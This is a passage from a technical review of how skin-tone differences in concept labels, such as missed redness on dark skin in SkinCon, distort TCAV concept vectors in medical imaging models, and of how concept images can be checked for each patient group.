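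For the other check, two dermatologists labelled 956 images independently, and their labels agreed with SkinCon's 94% of the time. If that figure counts all 48 concepts, it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The 323 images had about 3.4 labels each, so someone who marked nothing would agree with SkinCon on about 93% of the possible labels. Daneshjou and colleagues don't break the agreement down by skin tone, so a concept that the labeller often missed on dark skin could have passed both checks.

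They also used SkinCon to fit concept activation vectors for DeepDerm, a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, with 50 pairs of images for each of the 22 concepts. They then built a simple model that makes the same decision from the concept scores alone, and tested it on DDI. The AUC rose from DeepDerm's 0.63 to 0.73 for skin types III and IV, but only from 0.53 to 0.54 for types V and VI. For types I and II it was almost unchanged, at 0.64. The concepts were of little help for dark skin, but the vectors may not be the cause. DeepDerm itself was barely better than chance on dark skin, so it may not encode the concepts well there.

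### How redness looks on dark skin

Erythema often looks purple, brown or grey instead of red on skin types V and VI, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO*. They add that doctors underdiagnose inflammatory diseases such as eczema on darker skin or score them as milder. According to Li and colleagues, the British Association of Dermatologists issued guidance in 2021 on describing erythema in darker skin.

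SkinCon's list of concepts could add to the difficulty because it separates "purple", "gray" and "brown (hyperpigmentation)" from "erythema". A labeller can mark several concepts on one image, but might mark only "brown" when inflamed dark skin looks brownish. Only 85 images are labelled "purple" and 5 "gray", so these labels can't account for much missing erythema, but 760 are labelled "brown".

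### Labels for the same disease

Simply counting erythema labels on light and dark skin would be misleading, because the two groups of images show different diseases. Groh and colleagues found that the average skin type ranged from 1.77 for one form of skin cancer to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare disease that causes red, scaly patches. Li and colleagues therefore compared images of the same disease. They first removed near-duplicates, which left 2,217 of SkinCon's 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images, including 1,176 of light skin and 242 of dark skin.

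Their method was a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. If $P$ is the probability that an image has a given concept label, then

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_d + \beta D$$

Here $D$ is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin, and $\alpha_d$ is a separate constant for each disease $d$, which allows some diseases to be redder than others. The odds ratio for dark skin compared with light skin is $e^\beta$, which is assumed to be the same for every disease. Li and colleagues included only diseases that had at least ten images across the two skin groups combined, with both groups and both label values (present and absent) represented.

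For erythema, this gave the earlier odds ratio of 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). A labelling rate of 60% on light skin would then correspond to about 20% on dark skin, with a range of about 11% to 26% across that interval.

The pigment concepts showed the opposite pattern, with odds ratios of 6.19 for hyperpigmentation (darker patches) and 4.50 for hypopigmentation (lighter patches). A labelling rate of 10% on light skin would correspond to about 41% and 33% on dark skin, respectively.

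Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for two concepts that don't depend on colour, papule (a small bump) and scale (flaking skin), and found no clear difference between light and dark skin. This makes it less likely that the dark-skin photographs were worse or that the labeller took less care over them. The odds ratio for erythema stayed between 0.14 and 0.16 when they included the duplicates, used skin types from a second group of annotators, or did both.

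A model trained on the labels learned the same pattern. Its predictions for images it had not seen in training gave an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema (interval 0.17 to 0.32). The difference is smaller than in the labels, perhaps partly because the model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. When Li and colleagues converted the probabilities to yes or no, the ratio was again 0.17. The model never received skin type as an input, so it must have learned the pattern from the photographs.

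### Missed redness or a real difference?

The odds ratio doesn't establish that the labels are wrong. Two patients with the same disease can differ in its stage, its treatment or the body part photographed, and these may vary with skin tone. For the pigment concepts, part of the difference is probably real, because inflammation more often leaves dark or light patches on darker skin. These patches are also easier to see on darker skin, and dermatologists expect them there.

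To test their suspicion that poor visibility explains the gap for erythema, Li and colleagues used SkinCAP, a set of dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. If the labeller often missed redness on dark skin, the captions should mention redness more often for dark-skin images labelled "no erythema" than for light-skin ones. They didn't, and the odds ratio after adjusting for disease was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81. With only 109 images of seven diseases, this result is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

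The raw counts from the deduplicated images agree with this. Captions mentioned redness for 37 of 121 dark-skin images labelled "no erythema" (31%) and for 83 of 273 light-skin ones (30%). These similar rates suggest that the labeller missed redness about as often on light skin as on dark skin, or at least that SkinCon's labels are incomplete for everyone. But the dermatologists behind the captions saw the same photographs as the labeller, so they could have missed the same faint erythema. Settling the question would require examining the patients or having other evidence of inflammation, such as a biopsy.

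### Can software find or replace the labels?

Checking thousands of photographs by hand is laborious, so Li and colleagues tested three automatic ways to find missing erythema labels. Confident learning flags a label if a model trained without that image gives the label a low probability. The second method tracks how strongly the model favours the recorded label during training, and the third uses the model's uncertainty. The researchers counted a label as a likely omission if SkinCon's label was "no erythema" but the caption mentioned redness.

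As in the uncertainty test above, the baseline was a guess based only on how often SkinCon's images of that disease have the erythema label. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Images labelled "no erythema" | Disease only | Confident learning | Training record | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skin tones | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Light skin | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Dark skin | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

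All three methods did worse than the baseline, and on dark skin they were no better than guessing, probably because each method depends on a model trained on the labels the method is supposed to check. If the model has learned to predict less erythema on dark skin, a missing label there looks correct. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since the dermatologists who wrote about the images also proposed diagnoses and may have mentioned redness because they expected it for that disease. The dark-skin results also rest on only 37 likely omissions.

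Cleaning the labels with confident learning could make the imbalance worse. The method flagged "erythema present" as a probable mistake about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged "erythema absent" about half as often. A user who accepted these suggestions would disproportionately remove redness labels from dark-skin images and add them to light-skin ones.

Researchers also use models to label concepts in larger collections, which could spread such a pattern further. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on Derm7pt to label a collection of 33,126 skin images. In only 41 images did the model give a probability of at least 0.5 to a "blue-whitish veil", a hazy patch that suggests melanoma. The groups of images with the highest and lowest values for this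 concept differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, but by 1.22 in the label for blood vessels.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell these two groups apart and used TCAV to identify the concept it relied on. TCAV picked the veil in six of eight settings, but the researchers call this result circular because the concept images came from the same faulty labels as the classifier's training data. The study didn't compare skin tones, but the same problem could occur with redness. If the labels for a classifier and for its concept images both come from a model that rarely detects redness on dark skin, TCAV could confirm that the classifier uses "redness" without revealing the shared mistake.

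### What uneven labels would do to a concept vector

Li and colleagues tested a concept embedding model rather than TCAV. This is a variant of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. It learns from the concept labels, so a skewed label can change the model itself. With TCAV, the classifier may have been trained without SkinCon's labels. The labels would then affect only the choice of concept and comparison images, and therefore the concept vector computed from them.

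The size of this effect is easy to work out for the difference of averages. Take 1,000 invented images of one disease, 780 of light skin and 220 of dark skin, which is roughly the ratio in SkinCon. Suppose that 60% of the images in each group really show redness, but that the labeller marked it on 60% of the light-skin images and 20% of the dark-skin ones. A user who takes "erythema" images as concept images and "no erythema" images as comparison images would get these sets:

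| | Concept images | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin, red | 468 | 0 |
| Light skin, not red | 0 | 312 |
| Dark skin, red | 44 | 88 |
| Dark skin, not red | 0 | 88 |
| Total | 512 | 488 |

Dark skin makes up 9% of the concept images but 36% of the comparison images. Half of the dark-skin comparison images show the concept they are supposed to lack. A random sample of 50 concept images would include about four of dark skin, compared with 11 if the labels were correct.

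As before, let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the shifts that redness causes in the activations for light and dark skin, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ the average activations without redness. With correct labels, the vector would be $0.78\,d_A + 0.22\,d_B$. With the uneven labels, it is

$$v = 0.91\,d_A - 0.09\,d_B + 0.27\,(m_A - m_B)$$

The minus sign means that redness on dark skin counts slightly against "redness", because it is more common among the comparison images (88 of 488) than among the concept images (44 of 512). In practice, the labeller would probably miss the faintest redness, which shifts the activations less. If redness shifted the activations half as much in the missed images, the $d_B$ term would almost disappear. The vector would then represent redness on light skin plus a tendency towards light skin in general.

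The last term doesn't depend on whether the labeller made mistakes. If only 20% of the dark-skin images really showed redness, every label would be correct and the $d_B$ term would be positive, at 0.09. But the concept images would still contain far less dark skin than the comparison images, so the vector would include 0.27 times the difference between light and dark skin. Knowing why the labels differ is therefore less important for a TCAV user than it seems.

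Random comparison images wouldn't help if they came from the same 1,000 images. About half would be concept images, so subtracting their average would roughly halve the vector's length without changing its direction. The TCAV scores would therefore stay the same.

Measuring CAV accuracy with the same labels could also hide the problem. A classifier that called every dark-skin image "not red" would appear to be right for 80% of them but would actually be right for only 40%.

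For hyperpigmentation, the error would go the other way. If the labeller marked it on 10% of the light-skin images and 41% of the dark-skin ones, dark skin would make up 54% of the concept images but only 16% of the comparison images. The vector would then include 0.38 times the difference between dark and light skin. Suppose a model's output for "malignant" depends only on skin tone and is higher for light skin than for dark skin. TCAV could still make redness appear to count towards malignancy and hyperpigmentation against it.

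## What have studies found when they compare concept vectors across patient groups?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether TCAV concept vectors transfer between patient groups in medical imaging, whether the groups are defined by skin tone, race, sex or age. Such a test would use one trained network and one concept, such as redness, and fit a separate concept vector on each group's images. Researchers would then score the second group with both vectors and compare the results. Without such a test, what Popoola and Sheppard wrote about minority patients remains a hypothesis, although several teams have carried out parts of the test for other purposes.

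### Vectors from two collections of chest X-rays

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) compared concept vectors from two public collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), they fitted many vectors, each on 250 X-rays with the condition and 250 without.

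Concept vectors from different collections had a mean cosine similarity of 0.10, compared with about zero for random vectors. Much of this mismatch was noise, since even vectors from the same collection had a mean similarity of 0.27 or less. Averaging the vectors from each collection raised the similarity between collections to 0.41, while averages from the same collection were almost identical, at 0.97.

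Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the vectors are stable across datasets. That seems generous, because a cosine of 0.41 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. But the collections may be more alike than that, because noise in the averaged vectors would lower the cosine between them. Single vectors agree so weakly that each average would need about 100 independent vectors to reach a similarity of 0.97. That would take some 25,000 X-rays with atelectasis per average, so the averages probably reused many of the same images and still contained noise.

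It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the patients, because the collections come from different hospitals and software extracted their labels from radiologists' reports in different ways. There were also no TCAV scores to compare, because an autoencoder doesn't produce a diagnosis.

### Does one linear classifier work for every group?

A CAV comes from a linear classifier, and researchers have compared how well similar classifiers work across patient groups, though these classifiers detect diseases instead of concepts. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes logistic regression models fitted to the features that a fixed network extracts from chest X-rays. Within one hospital, the AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but the rate of false alarms did when every group had the same threshold. The AUC differed significantly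 between men and women in only one dataset.

These results are mildly encouraging for TCAV because it doesn't use the threshold. However, a vector that ranks images well in both groups may still have the wrong direction for one or both.

In dermatology, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports a similar exercise with the skin photographs in DDI. Among images of comparable diseases, performance differed between skin tones by 0.10 to 0.18, and neither light nor dark skin consistently had better results. Unfamiliar diseases had a much larger effect. For a model trained on skin cancer images, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell from 0.62 to 0.21 on other conditions. A user who collects concept images may therefore have as much reason to worry about the mix of diseases as about the mix of skin tones. A redness vector based on eczema might work poorly for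 another disease even when the skin tone is the same.

### Visual Concept Ranking

Janizek and colleagues came closest to comparing TCAV scores between patient groups. They explained one model separately for light and dark skin using Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), which fits concept vectors without anyone choosing concept images. The user instead supplies unlabelled images and a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatology terms.

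A second model, OpenCLIP, rates how well each word fits each image. It converts images and text into vectors in a shared space, so the rating is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the word's. The software then runs the images through the model under study and fits a linear regression that predicts a word's ratings from the activations. If $A$ contains the activations, with one row per image, and $y_k$ contains the ratings for word $k$, the regression weights are

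$$\hat{w}_k = \arg\min_{w} \; \lVert A w - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, many sets of weights would fit equally well, because there are thousands of activations and only hundreds of images. The CAV is the vector of weights scaled to length 1.

VCR measures sensitivity with the same derivative as TCAV, but averages the values instead of counting how many are positive. The software repeats the whole procedure on resampled images and tests whether the average differs from zero. Unlike the original TCAV significance test, this one also varies the images that define the concept. With 20,000 words, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0000025.

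Janizek and colleagues first tried VCR on pictures of simple shapes, where they could control what a model learned. They trained copies of the model OpenFlamingo-4B to label pictures "positive" or "negative", and varied how closely features such as "red" or "square" went with each label. They measured a feature's true effect as the difference in the model's output between pictures with and without it. Across 800 results, the correlation between VCR scores and true effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but VCR failed on the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom.

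Another of their tests is more relevant to patient groups. In the training pictures, one feature appeared in every positive picture and no negative ones. A second appeared in 10% of the positive pictures and 90% of the negative ones, so the model learned to treat it as evidence against a positive label. The researchers then reversed the second feature's pattern in the pictures they used for the explanation, putting it in 80% of the positive pictures and 20% of the negative ones.

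VCR still gave the second feature the correct, negative sign in 92% of 60 trained models. A simpler method that only correlates OpenCLIP's ratings with the model's outputs was right in 18%. It usually failed because the second feature now tended to appear alongside the first, and the first caused the model to output "positive".

The reversal could have distorted the concept vectors too. About 80% of the pictures used for the explanation that had the second feature also had the first, compared with 20% of those without the second. A difference of averages would therefore have included 0.6 times the direction of the first feature. In the earlier example of mismatched patient groups, 0.4 times the group difference was enough to reverse the minority's sign. The regression still got most signs right, which suggests that a fitted vector can withstand some mismatch. But a network can probably separate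 colours from shapes more easily than redness from skin tone.

### Ink marks on light and dark skin

Janizek and colleagues used VCR to study why worked examples in the prompt had helped a commercial model on dark skin but hurt it on light skin. An open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, behaved the same way. The researchers then produced four explanations from the DDI photographs, one for each combination of skin group (types I and II or types V and VI) and prompt (with or without worked examples).

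In three of the four, all except light skin with worked examples, one or both of the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots caused by bleeding under the skin) significantly raised the output for "malignant". The researchers saw blue or purple ink in the photographs that lay furthest along these two vectors. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so the marks are a shortcut for predicting cancer.

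To check this interpretation, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of light and dark skin without lesions, and drew four purple dots on each. Without worked examples in the prompt, the dots made the answer "malignant" more likely for both skin groups. With worked examples, the dots had this effect only on dark skin, as expected from the VCR results. The dots were the same colour in every picture and would have stood out more on light skin, so poor contrast can't explain why the effect disappeared there.

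Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may be more common in the example photographs of one skin group than of the other, but they don't test this. It is also unclear how much the ink would change a real patient's diagnosis, because the pictures were artificial and showed no lesions.

The experiment is good evidence that the model treated the two groups differently and that the explanations described this correctly. But it doesn't show whether concept images of light skin would give misleading results for dark skin. VCR normally uses the same images to fit the vectors and to measure the model's response, so each group's explanation would use vectors fitted to its own images. The researchers compared the groups' scores but didn't compare the directions of their vectors or apply one group's vectors to the other. Ink would also have been an easier case for such a test than redness.

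### Vectors with the wrong name

If Janizek and colleagues had trusted the name "purpura/petechiae", they would have concluded that the model was detecting bleeding under the skin, a real medical sign. They might have looked for a clinical reason why it mattered more on dark skin.

Several other concept names were misleading. The vector for "hair" responded mainly to scalps, while "collar", "neck" and "teeth" responded to lesions on the face. In chest X-rays, "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The researchers confirmed that scalp and face backgrounds lowered the probability of "malignant", but tested this only on light skin.

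Even for simple shapes, the results depended on the concept names. The words "empty" and "filled" gave no significant results, but "loops" and "spots" did. The researchers had expected to use "striped" and "solid", but "bars" and "cube" worked instead. They switched to the new names after seeing which words scored highest, so the validation results are probably better than a user would get by naming the concepts in advance.

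TCAV can produce the same kind of error, except that the user supplies the wrong name, and the error may differ between patient groups. For example, light-skin images labelled "purpura" might really show purpura, while most of the dark-skin ones show ink because purpura is harder to see on dark skin. If a user fits a separate vector for each group and calls both "purpura", comparing their scores means comparing a medical sign with a shortcut. Automatic labelling could make this more likely, since Li and colleagues found that a model trained on SkinCon's labels repeated the labels' skin-tone pattern on new images.

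Even a concept with a sensible name can carry information about a group. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model built to recognise 200 activities in 20,792 photographs of people. Most of its concepts were objects or places, such as "kettle" and "beach". The researchers measured how much more the model's predictions revealed about a person's gender than those of an equally accurate model with random errors would. The excess was 8.2% for the concept model and 8.7% for an ordinary network, so using concepts barely reduced it. When the researchers removed the concepts most closely tied to gender and retrained the model, its predictions still revealed gender through other concepts. The study used photographs rather than medical images, and its concepts came from words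 rather than CAVs, but a "redness" score could carry information about skin tone in much the same way.

### Race as the concept

In *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024), Correa, Pahwa and colleagues used CAVs to try to reduce racial disparities in models for chest X-rays and mammograms, with race itself as the concept. They gave a network two outputs, one for the medical task and one for the patient's race, and trained its shared layers to improve the medical predictions and worsen the race predictions. Retraining every layer this way can harm the medical predictions, so they used CAVs to find the layers that encoded race and retrained the network only up to those layers.

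On chest X-rays from outside sources, the average AUC was 0.87 after this treatment, compared with 0.57 for the original model and 0.81 for one fine-tuned in the usual way. On outside mammograms, mostly of Hispanic patients, it rose from 0.80 to 0.86. These averages measure how well the models worked on new patients, not how much their performance differed between racial groups.

An earlier version of the project, *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), did report results by race. It used 137,985 chest X-rays from 73,372 patients and 34,134 mammograms from 17,393 patients, all from Emory University hospital. To find the layers that mattered for race, the researchers deleted a tenth of the filters in a layer and measured how much worse the network became at predicting race. They didn't yet use CAVs.

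They then divided each group's true positive rate (the share of cases that the model finds) by that of white patients, and counted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. In the chest X-rays, only oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell outside this range, and partial retraining lowered its ratio from 1.33 to 1.11. The mammogram model sorted images by breast tissue density. For Asian patients with low-density tissue, retraining lowered the ratio from 3.37 to 1.67, which is still far outside the fair range. Retraining also reduced the share of images in the least dense class that the model found, from 86% to 68%.

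The ratio of 3.37 is puzzling. Taken literally, it means that the model found at most 30% of white patients' cases, yet it found 77% to 86% of all cases in the two low-density classes. The ratio may be inverted, in which case the model missed at least 70% of the Asian patients' cases. Members of the group later worked on skin lesions. In *Adversarial Debiasing techniques towards 'fair' skin lesion classification*, Correa-Medero, Patel and Banerjee (2023) wanted to reduce the effect of skin tone on the accuracy of lesion classifiers.

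Tong and Kagal also used the group as the concept, comparing TCAV scores for "man" and "woman". They froze the early layers of their networks and reused the same concept vectors for models with different degrees of bias, so differences in scores between those models came from the later layers, not from changes in the vectors.

None of these studies tested whether the vector for a medical sign suits each group. But the work on X-rays is relevant to the formula for a mismatched vector, which includes a multiple of the difference between the groups' average activations. If a linear classifier can predict race from the activations in a network's layers, this difference is large enough to distort other vectors, even when the images don't show skin colour.

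Whether that would change the TCAV scores depends on how much the diagnosis relies on the same direction. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 230,697 X-rays and six image models. A linear classifier could distinguish Black from white patients using the models' features, with an average AUC of 0.83. The researchers then removed the part of the features that varied linearly with race and fitted new classifiers for ten findings, such as oedema. The AUC fell by only 0.0015 on average. Removing the part that varied linearly with heart failure lowered it by 0.018, although heart failure was harder to predict from the features than race.

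This suggests that some contamination by race might do little harm to TCAV scores in chest X-rays. If moving along the race direction barely changes the model's output, adding some of that direction to a vector for oedema barely changes the model's sensitivity to that vector. But the researchers fitted new classifiers after each removal, and these could compensate by using related features, so a classifier already in use may depend more on the race direction. A non-linear model could also still predict the patients' race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91.

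The same study casts some doubt on using CAVs to decide which layers to correct. The AUC for the ten findings differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the drop from removing race. Similarly, in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), a network's early layers encoded race most weakly, but classifiers based on them had the largest performance gaps between groups. If race is easy to read from a layer, that doesn't necessarily mean the layer causes unequal performance.

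### Words instead of example images

*Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models* (Bertolini, Comte and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method that needs no example images for a concept. Like VCR, it uses a model that represents images and words as vectors in the same space. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the image vectors to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They then approximated its weights with a weighted sum of the vectors for words such as "globular", "sharp" and "narrow". A high positive weight means that the word is associated with X-rays the classifier would classify as diseased.

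They deliberately biased the data to see whether the word weights would reveal it. First they blurred the X-rays in one class or changed their brightness. Blurring increased the weight of the word "blurred" with CLIP, a general model, but barely did so with UniMedCLIP, a medical model. Brightness changes showed up in the weight of "dark" with CLIP and "bright" with UniMedCLIP.

Bertolini and colleagues then increased the proportion of men among the diseased patients and reduced it among the healthy ones, in steps of 5%, 15% and 25%. This should have raised the weight for "male" and lowered the weight for "female". Neither changed much, and "female" had the higher weight throughout.

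The researchers think it more likely that the words didn't match how the models represent sex in X-rays than that the classifier hadn't learned to use the patients' sex. When they checked the 100 images that the method ranked as most typical of "male" and of "female", its choices were little better than guesses. X-rays also tended to lie closer to "male" than to "female", whatever the patient's sex. When the researchers mapped the parts of a woman's X-ray that CLIP associated with each word, the two maps were nearly the same, and neither concentrated on the breasts.

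The images probably did contain information about sex. In the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, a linear classifier could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.94, using features from models that included a version of CLIP. However, Bertolini and colleagues checked how the models represent sex, not whether the diagnostic classifier had begun to diagnose men too often. It is therefore uncertain whether that classifier had picked up a bias and, if so, how large a bias the method missed.

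TCAV would avoid this problem with words, because a user could define "male" with X-rays of men. VCR might not, because it relies on OpenCLIP to match words to images. If OpenCLIP recognised purpura on light skin but not on dark skin, its ratings for the dark-skin images would be unreliable. A regression on those ratings would give a poor vector, even if the user supplied many images of dark skin.

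## How can concept images be chosen and checked for every patient group?

Anyone applying TCAV to a mixed patient population can guard against most of these distortions by following the eight steps in the table. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, usually to find artefacts rather than to compare patient groups, but there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
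|---|---|---|
| 1. Report each group's share of the concept and comparison images | Readers can't tell whose images define the concept | Needs no test, but medical studies rarely do it |
| 2. Match the shares between the two sets | The vector partly measures group membership | Follows from the formula for the vector, but untested on patient groups |
| 3. Review the labels within each group | Missed signs put images in the wrong set | Three automatic methods failed for redness |
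| 4. Measure CAV accuracy by group | The vector or the network fails to recognise the concept in one group | Tested for classifiers of diseases, not concepts |
| 5. Fit a vector for each group and compare them | The concept looks different in different groups | Tested between image collections, not patient groups |
| 6. Report group TCAV scores with intervals | Small samples produce chance differences | Standard statistics, plus measurements of how much scores vary between runs |
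| 7. Inspect the top-ranked images in each group | The vector has the wrong name | Has exposed ink marks, rulers and pacemakers |
| 8. Alter the concept in real images | The score doesn't match the model's behaviour | Works for pasted objects, but untested for redness |

### Choosing the images

Before collecting images, researchers should define each concept in writing, including how the sign looks in every patient group. Popoola and Sheppard point out that the choice of concepts already encodes cultural and social assumptions, as the word "redness" does.

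For both sets, the user should then report the number of images and patients from each group, where they came from and how the groups were defined. The choice of groups can change the result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compares the accuracy of three networks across skin tones. The gaps in accuracy were between 5.1 and 8.1 percentage points with three skin-tone groups, but between 10.3 and 11.5 with six. Some of this increase may be chance, because smaller groups give noisier figures, but broad groups can also hide a real difference.

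The simplest way to match the two sets is to draw the same share of each from every group, which may mean discarding many images. With the difference of averages, there is a less wasteful option. The user can subtract the averages within each group and then combine the results:

$$v = \sum_g w_g \left(\bar{a}_g^{\,\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_g^{\,\text{comparison}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{a}_g$ is the average activation for group $g$, and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1. The difference between the groups cancels out even if they make up different shares of the two sets. In the earlier example of uneven erythema labels, the ordinary difference of averages was $0.91\,d_A - 0.09\,d_B + 0.27\,(m_A - m_B)$. Subtracting within groups, with weights of 0.78 and 0.22, removes the skin-tone term and gives $0.78\,d_A + 0.11\,d_B$. The missed labels still halve the contribution of redness on dark skin, but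 they no longer reverse it.

Weighting the groups equally would give the minority's version of the concept more influence, but it would also make the vector noisier. With 54 majority and six minority images in each set, the noise variance would nearly triple. Matching the sets by group does not remove other differences between them, so within each group the two sets should also have a similar mix of diseases, body parts and cameras.

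Larger image collections would help. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) introduces SkinLex, which combines SkinCon with three other sources and is five times as large as SkinCon. Where a source had free text instead of concept labels, a language model converted the experts' descriptions into SkinCon's concepts. Experts may not have mentioned every visible sign, so labelling a concept "absent" in these sources is risky. If most dark-skin images came from one source and most light-skin images from another, differences between cameras and annotators would look like differences between patients.

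### Reviewing the labels

Li and colleagues suggest that dataset makers report an odds ratio by skin tone for every concept, adjusted for disease. They also want annotation guidelines to describe colour signs as they appear on dark skin. It is not yet clear how much these proposals would improve the labels.

An overall count of suspicious labels can hide differences between patient groups. Confident learning flagged erythema labels 1.3 to 1.5 times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but the difference was not significant because opposite trends for "present" and "absent" labels partly cancelled out. Reviewers should therefore count suspicious "present" and "absent" labels separately.

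Annotators should label the images without seeing the existing labels and, where possible, consult clinical notes or biopsy results as well as the photographs.

### What CAV accuracy can tell

With reviewed labels, the user can measure how well the shared vector separates images with the concept from those without it in each group. AUC is worth reporting alongside accuracy because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the threshold.

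If both are low for one group, its TCAV score is weak evidence about the model. The labels or the vector may be faulty, or the layer may barely encode the concept for these patients. To find out which, the user can train a new linear classifier on the group's own images. If it does much better than the shared one, the layer contains the information and the shared vector was the problem. If it also fails, despite plenty of reliable images, weak encoding is the more likely cause. Another layer may still work, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors in several layers in any case.

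When a concept is detected accurately in a group but its TCAV score there is low, this suggests that the model is the cause. Suppose the AUC for redness is 0.9 on both light and dark skin, but the TCAV scores for "abnormal" are 0.9 on light skin and 0.3 on dark skin. The network apparently recognises redness in both groups but uses it differently. This is a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't prove that the network uses redness differently, because even an accurate vector can point the wrong way for one group.

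The choice of layer can also make this comparison meaningless. If only a linear step follows the layer, a shared concept vector gives every group the same score, either 0 or 1, even if the model treats the groups differently. Comparing group scores therefore requires a layer with non-linear steps after it.

### Comparing vectors from different groups

Fitting a separate concept vector on each group's images shows whether the concept has the same direction in both groups. The baseline is the similarity between vectors fitted repeatedly for a single group. Nicolson and colleagues fitted each of their melanoma vectors 30 times, varying only the random comparison images. A baseline for patient groups should also vary the concept images, and every vector should use the same number of images.

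In the earlier example with 1,000 activations, a vector from 60 images per set had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the true direction. Because of noise, two such vectors from separate samples of the same group would have a similarity of only about 0.75. A similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for light and dark skin would therefore not suggest a difference between the groups, but 0.4 would.

If the noise in the vectors is independent, the user can correct for it. Let $c_{AB}$ be the average similarity between vectors from the two groups, and $c_{AA}$ and $c_{BB}$ the averages within each group. Then the similarity of the true directions is roughly

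$$\cos(v, w) \approx \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}}$$

The chest X-ray vectors of Maksudov, Curran and Mileo allow a rough check of the correction. The vectors' similarity was 0.10 between collections and at most 0.27 within a single collection, so the corrected similarity is at least 0.37. This is consistent with the 0.41 that the researchers found after averaging many vectors.

The user should then score the minority's images with both vectors. If the scores agree, a difference in direction hardly matters for this class. If they don't, the choice of concept images changes the explanation, and the user needs other evidence to decide which vector to trust.

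Permanently giving each group its own vector would require a group label for every concept image, and many collections have no such labels. It would also require many images per group, which becomes infeasible once the groups combine skin tone with age and sex. A patient between two categories could get a different explanation depending on which label the annotator chose.

The groups' scores may not be comparable either. A noisy vector gives more images the wrong sign, which pulls a high score towards 0.5. For example, if every image's gradient in the same layer of 1,000 activations has a cosine of 0.05 with the true direction of redness, the correct score is 1 for both groups. Vectors from 60 images per set would give an average score of 0.997, but vectors from six per set would give 0.81. A user could mistake this gap for unequal treatment by the model. Even with equal numbers of images,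 one group's vector might represent redness and the other's an ink mark. Group-specific vectors are therefore more useful for checking the shared vector than for replacing it.

### How precise is a group's score?

A TCAV score is a proportion, so the usual formula gives an approximate 95% interval for a score $s$ from $n$ patients with one image each:

$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For a TCAV score of 0.7, 50 patients give an interval of about ±0.13, from 0.57 to 0.83. With 1,000 patients, it shrinks to about ±0.03. A user would need about 320 patients to get ±0.05.

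Fifty images per group is realistic, since the DDI collection has only 48 images of malignant lesions on skin types V and VI, and 49 on types I and II, according to *BiasICL* (2025). If both groups scored around 0.7 for "malignant", the interval for the difference between them would be about ±0.18, so a study of this size could easily miss a gap of 0.15.

The formula treats the vector as fixed, although a new set of comparison images would give a slightly different one. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the effect of this variation for patterns such as "striped" in a photo classifier. Their fitted curves imply that the TCAV score from a single run with 50 comparison images has a standard deviation of about 0.046. If a medical model behaved similarly, the interval would grow from ±0.13 to ±0.16 for 50 patients, and from ±0.03 to about ±0.095 for 1,000. Averaging 20 independent runs would reduce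 these to about ±0.13 and ±0.035. More runs therefore narrow the interval considerably for the larger group, but the smaller group's interval stays wide because it has too few patients.

Those runs all used the same concept images. For a fuller interval, the user can resample the patients who supply the concept images, those who supply the comparison images and those whose images are scored. In each round, the user calculates both groups' scores with the same vector and records the difference. Resampling patients instead of single images avoids counting ten photographs of one person as ten independent cases.

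The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero when the score is 0 or 1, so these scores need a different formula. If all 50 images have a positive sensitivity, the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 0.93 to 1. Intervals of this kind don't account for the error from a concept vector that consistently points in the wrong direction.

### Looking at the images and changing them

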